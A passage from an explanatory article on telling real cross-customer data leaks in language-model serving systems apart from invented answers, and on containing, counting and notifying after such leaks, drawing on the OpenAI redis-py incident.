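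| Company's position | Confirmed the leak and explained the cause | No public comment reported | Confirmed errors; reportedly investigating the leak claim |

### Telling a leak from an invented answer

If a model is asked whether it has leaked someone's data, neither an admission nor a denial is useful evidence, because the model has no access to the engine's page records or other customers' requests. It generates a plausible reply, and an accusing question makes an apology more likely.

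The investigator should first rule out ordinary sources of the text, such as an earlier conversation, an uploaded file, a web search or a cache in the customer's own application. The text may also be public. In 2025, according to vc.ru, some Meta AI users accidentally published private chats through a sharing feature, so strangers could read real conversations without any fault in the serving system.

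The strongest evidence of contamination is a match between the suspicious answer and another customer's request. If the answer contains a random ten-digit order number and the day's requests contained a million such numbers, an invented number would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching one of them. A common name and a city could easily match by chance, so the investigator should look for details that are rare and unrelated to the customer's own prompt.

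Investigators also need records showing that the text could have passed from one request to the other. The other request must have started before the suspect text appeared, and the two requests must have shared a worker, a store or another component. If both conditions hold and several rare details match, a leak is by far the most likely explanation. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence against a leak, because the logs may be incomplete or the model may have paraphrased the text.

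Next, the investigator can send the reported prompt to an isolated worker with an empty cache. If similar text comes back, the model is probably inventing it or repeating something from its training data. Repeating private training data is also serious, but needs a different remedy. If the isolated worker answers normally, the investigator can replay the original traffic around the request, including its timing and cancellations, and see whether the fault returns.

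Outsiders can do part of this with openly published models. For DeepSeek, somebody could run the same version on a private machine, if its weights are available, and enter the same unfinished marker. If the answers still seemed to contain strangers' questions, those questions couldn't have come from other users, because the machine would have none. That result wouldn't rule out a fault in the public service, but it would make the reports of one much less convincing.

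Marker strings allow a safer test of the live service because they expose no customer's data. If a marker from one test account appears in another's answers under the suspected conditions, the leak is real. If it doesn't appear, there may still be a leak that occurs under different conditions.

A customer who receives a suspicious answer should save the request ID, the exact time, the model name and the full response, and send them privately to the provider. Posting a screenshot may expose another person's text to many more people.

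### What to do after a likely leak

The operator should stop the exposure before the cause is certain. If the records suggest the cause is an external store, disconnecting the store may be enough. If they suggest it is page handling inside the engine, the operator has to withdraw the model. Waiting for proof would leave other customers exposed, while acting on a false alarm would reduce capacity somewhat or cause a short outage.

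The operator should stop sending traffic to the affected workers but leave their processes running, because restarting them immediately would destroy evidence. The operator should then copy the page records, cache indexes, configuration and logs. The copy may contain private text, so it should be encrypted, with restricted access and a set date for deletion.

The operator can then purge the contaminated state, including the workers' caches, the external store and any cache of finished answers. The operator also needs to check saved conversations for leaked passages. If one remains in a conversation's history, the application sends it back to the model with the next message, and the engine caches it again under the wrong customer's key.

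The operator's records determine how precisely it can count affected requests. If every response includes a digest of its cached state's provenance, a search for mismatches finds every case the digest covers. If the operator knows only the conditions that trigger the fault, it can count the requests that met them to get an upper limit on the number affected.

A sample of the logs gives only a rough estimate of how many requests were affected. Suppose the operator kept a random 2% of the logs and found three affected requests in them. The best estimate is 150 in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31 to 438. The operator also can't identify the other affected customers from the sample, so it may have to notify everyone who could have been affected.

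OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the subscribers whose payment details might have been visible. It believed that far fewer subscribers' details had reached someone else, because another user would have had to open a particular page or email. An operator should report both the number of people who might have been exposed and the number who were, if it can, and explain which number it has confirmed.

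Notices have to reach both the people whose text leaked and those who received it. People whose text leaked may need to replace passwords or access keys, and recipients should delete what they received. If the affected customer is a gateway or another company, it has to pass the notice on to its own users. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company responsible for personal data normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, possibly before the investigation is finished.

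Before restoring the service, the operator should add a permanent test for the fault. The test must fail on the old software and pass on the new, and it should cover the whole class of fault rather than only the case customers noticed. In a comment under flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, a reader claims that the first redis-py fix was incomplete and that cancelled commands could still leave a connection in an unsafe state. The claim is unverified, but a test that cancels every type of command at many different moments would have shown whether it was true.

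OpenAI also added a check that cached data belongs to the requesting user, and improved its logs to confirm that the leak had stopped. A model service can do the equivalent by keeping the provenance check and the marker test running on every customer route after the repair.
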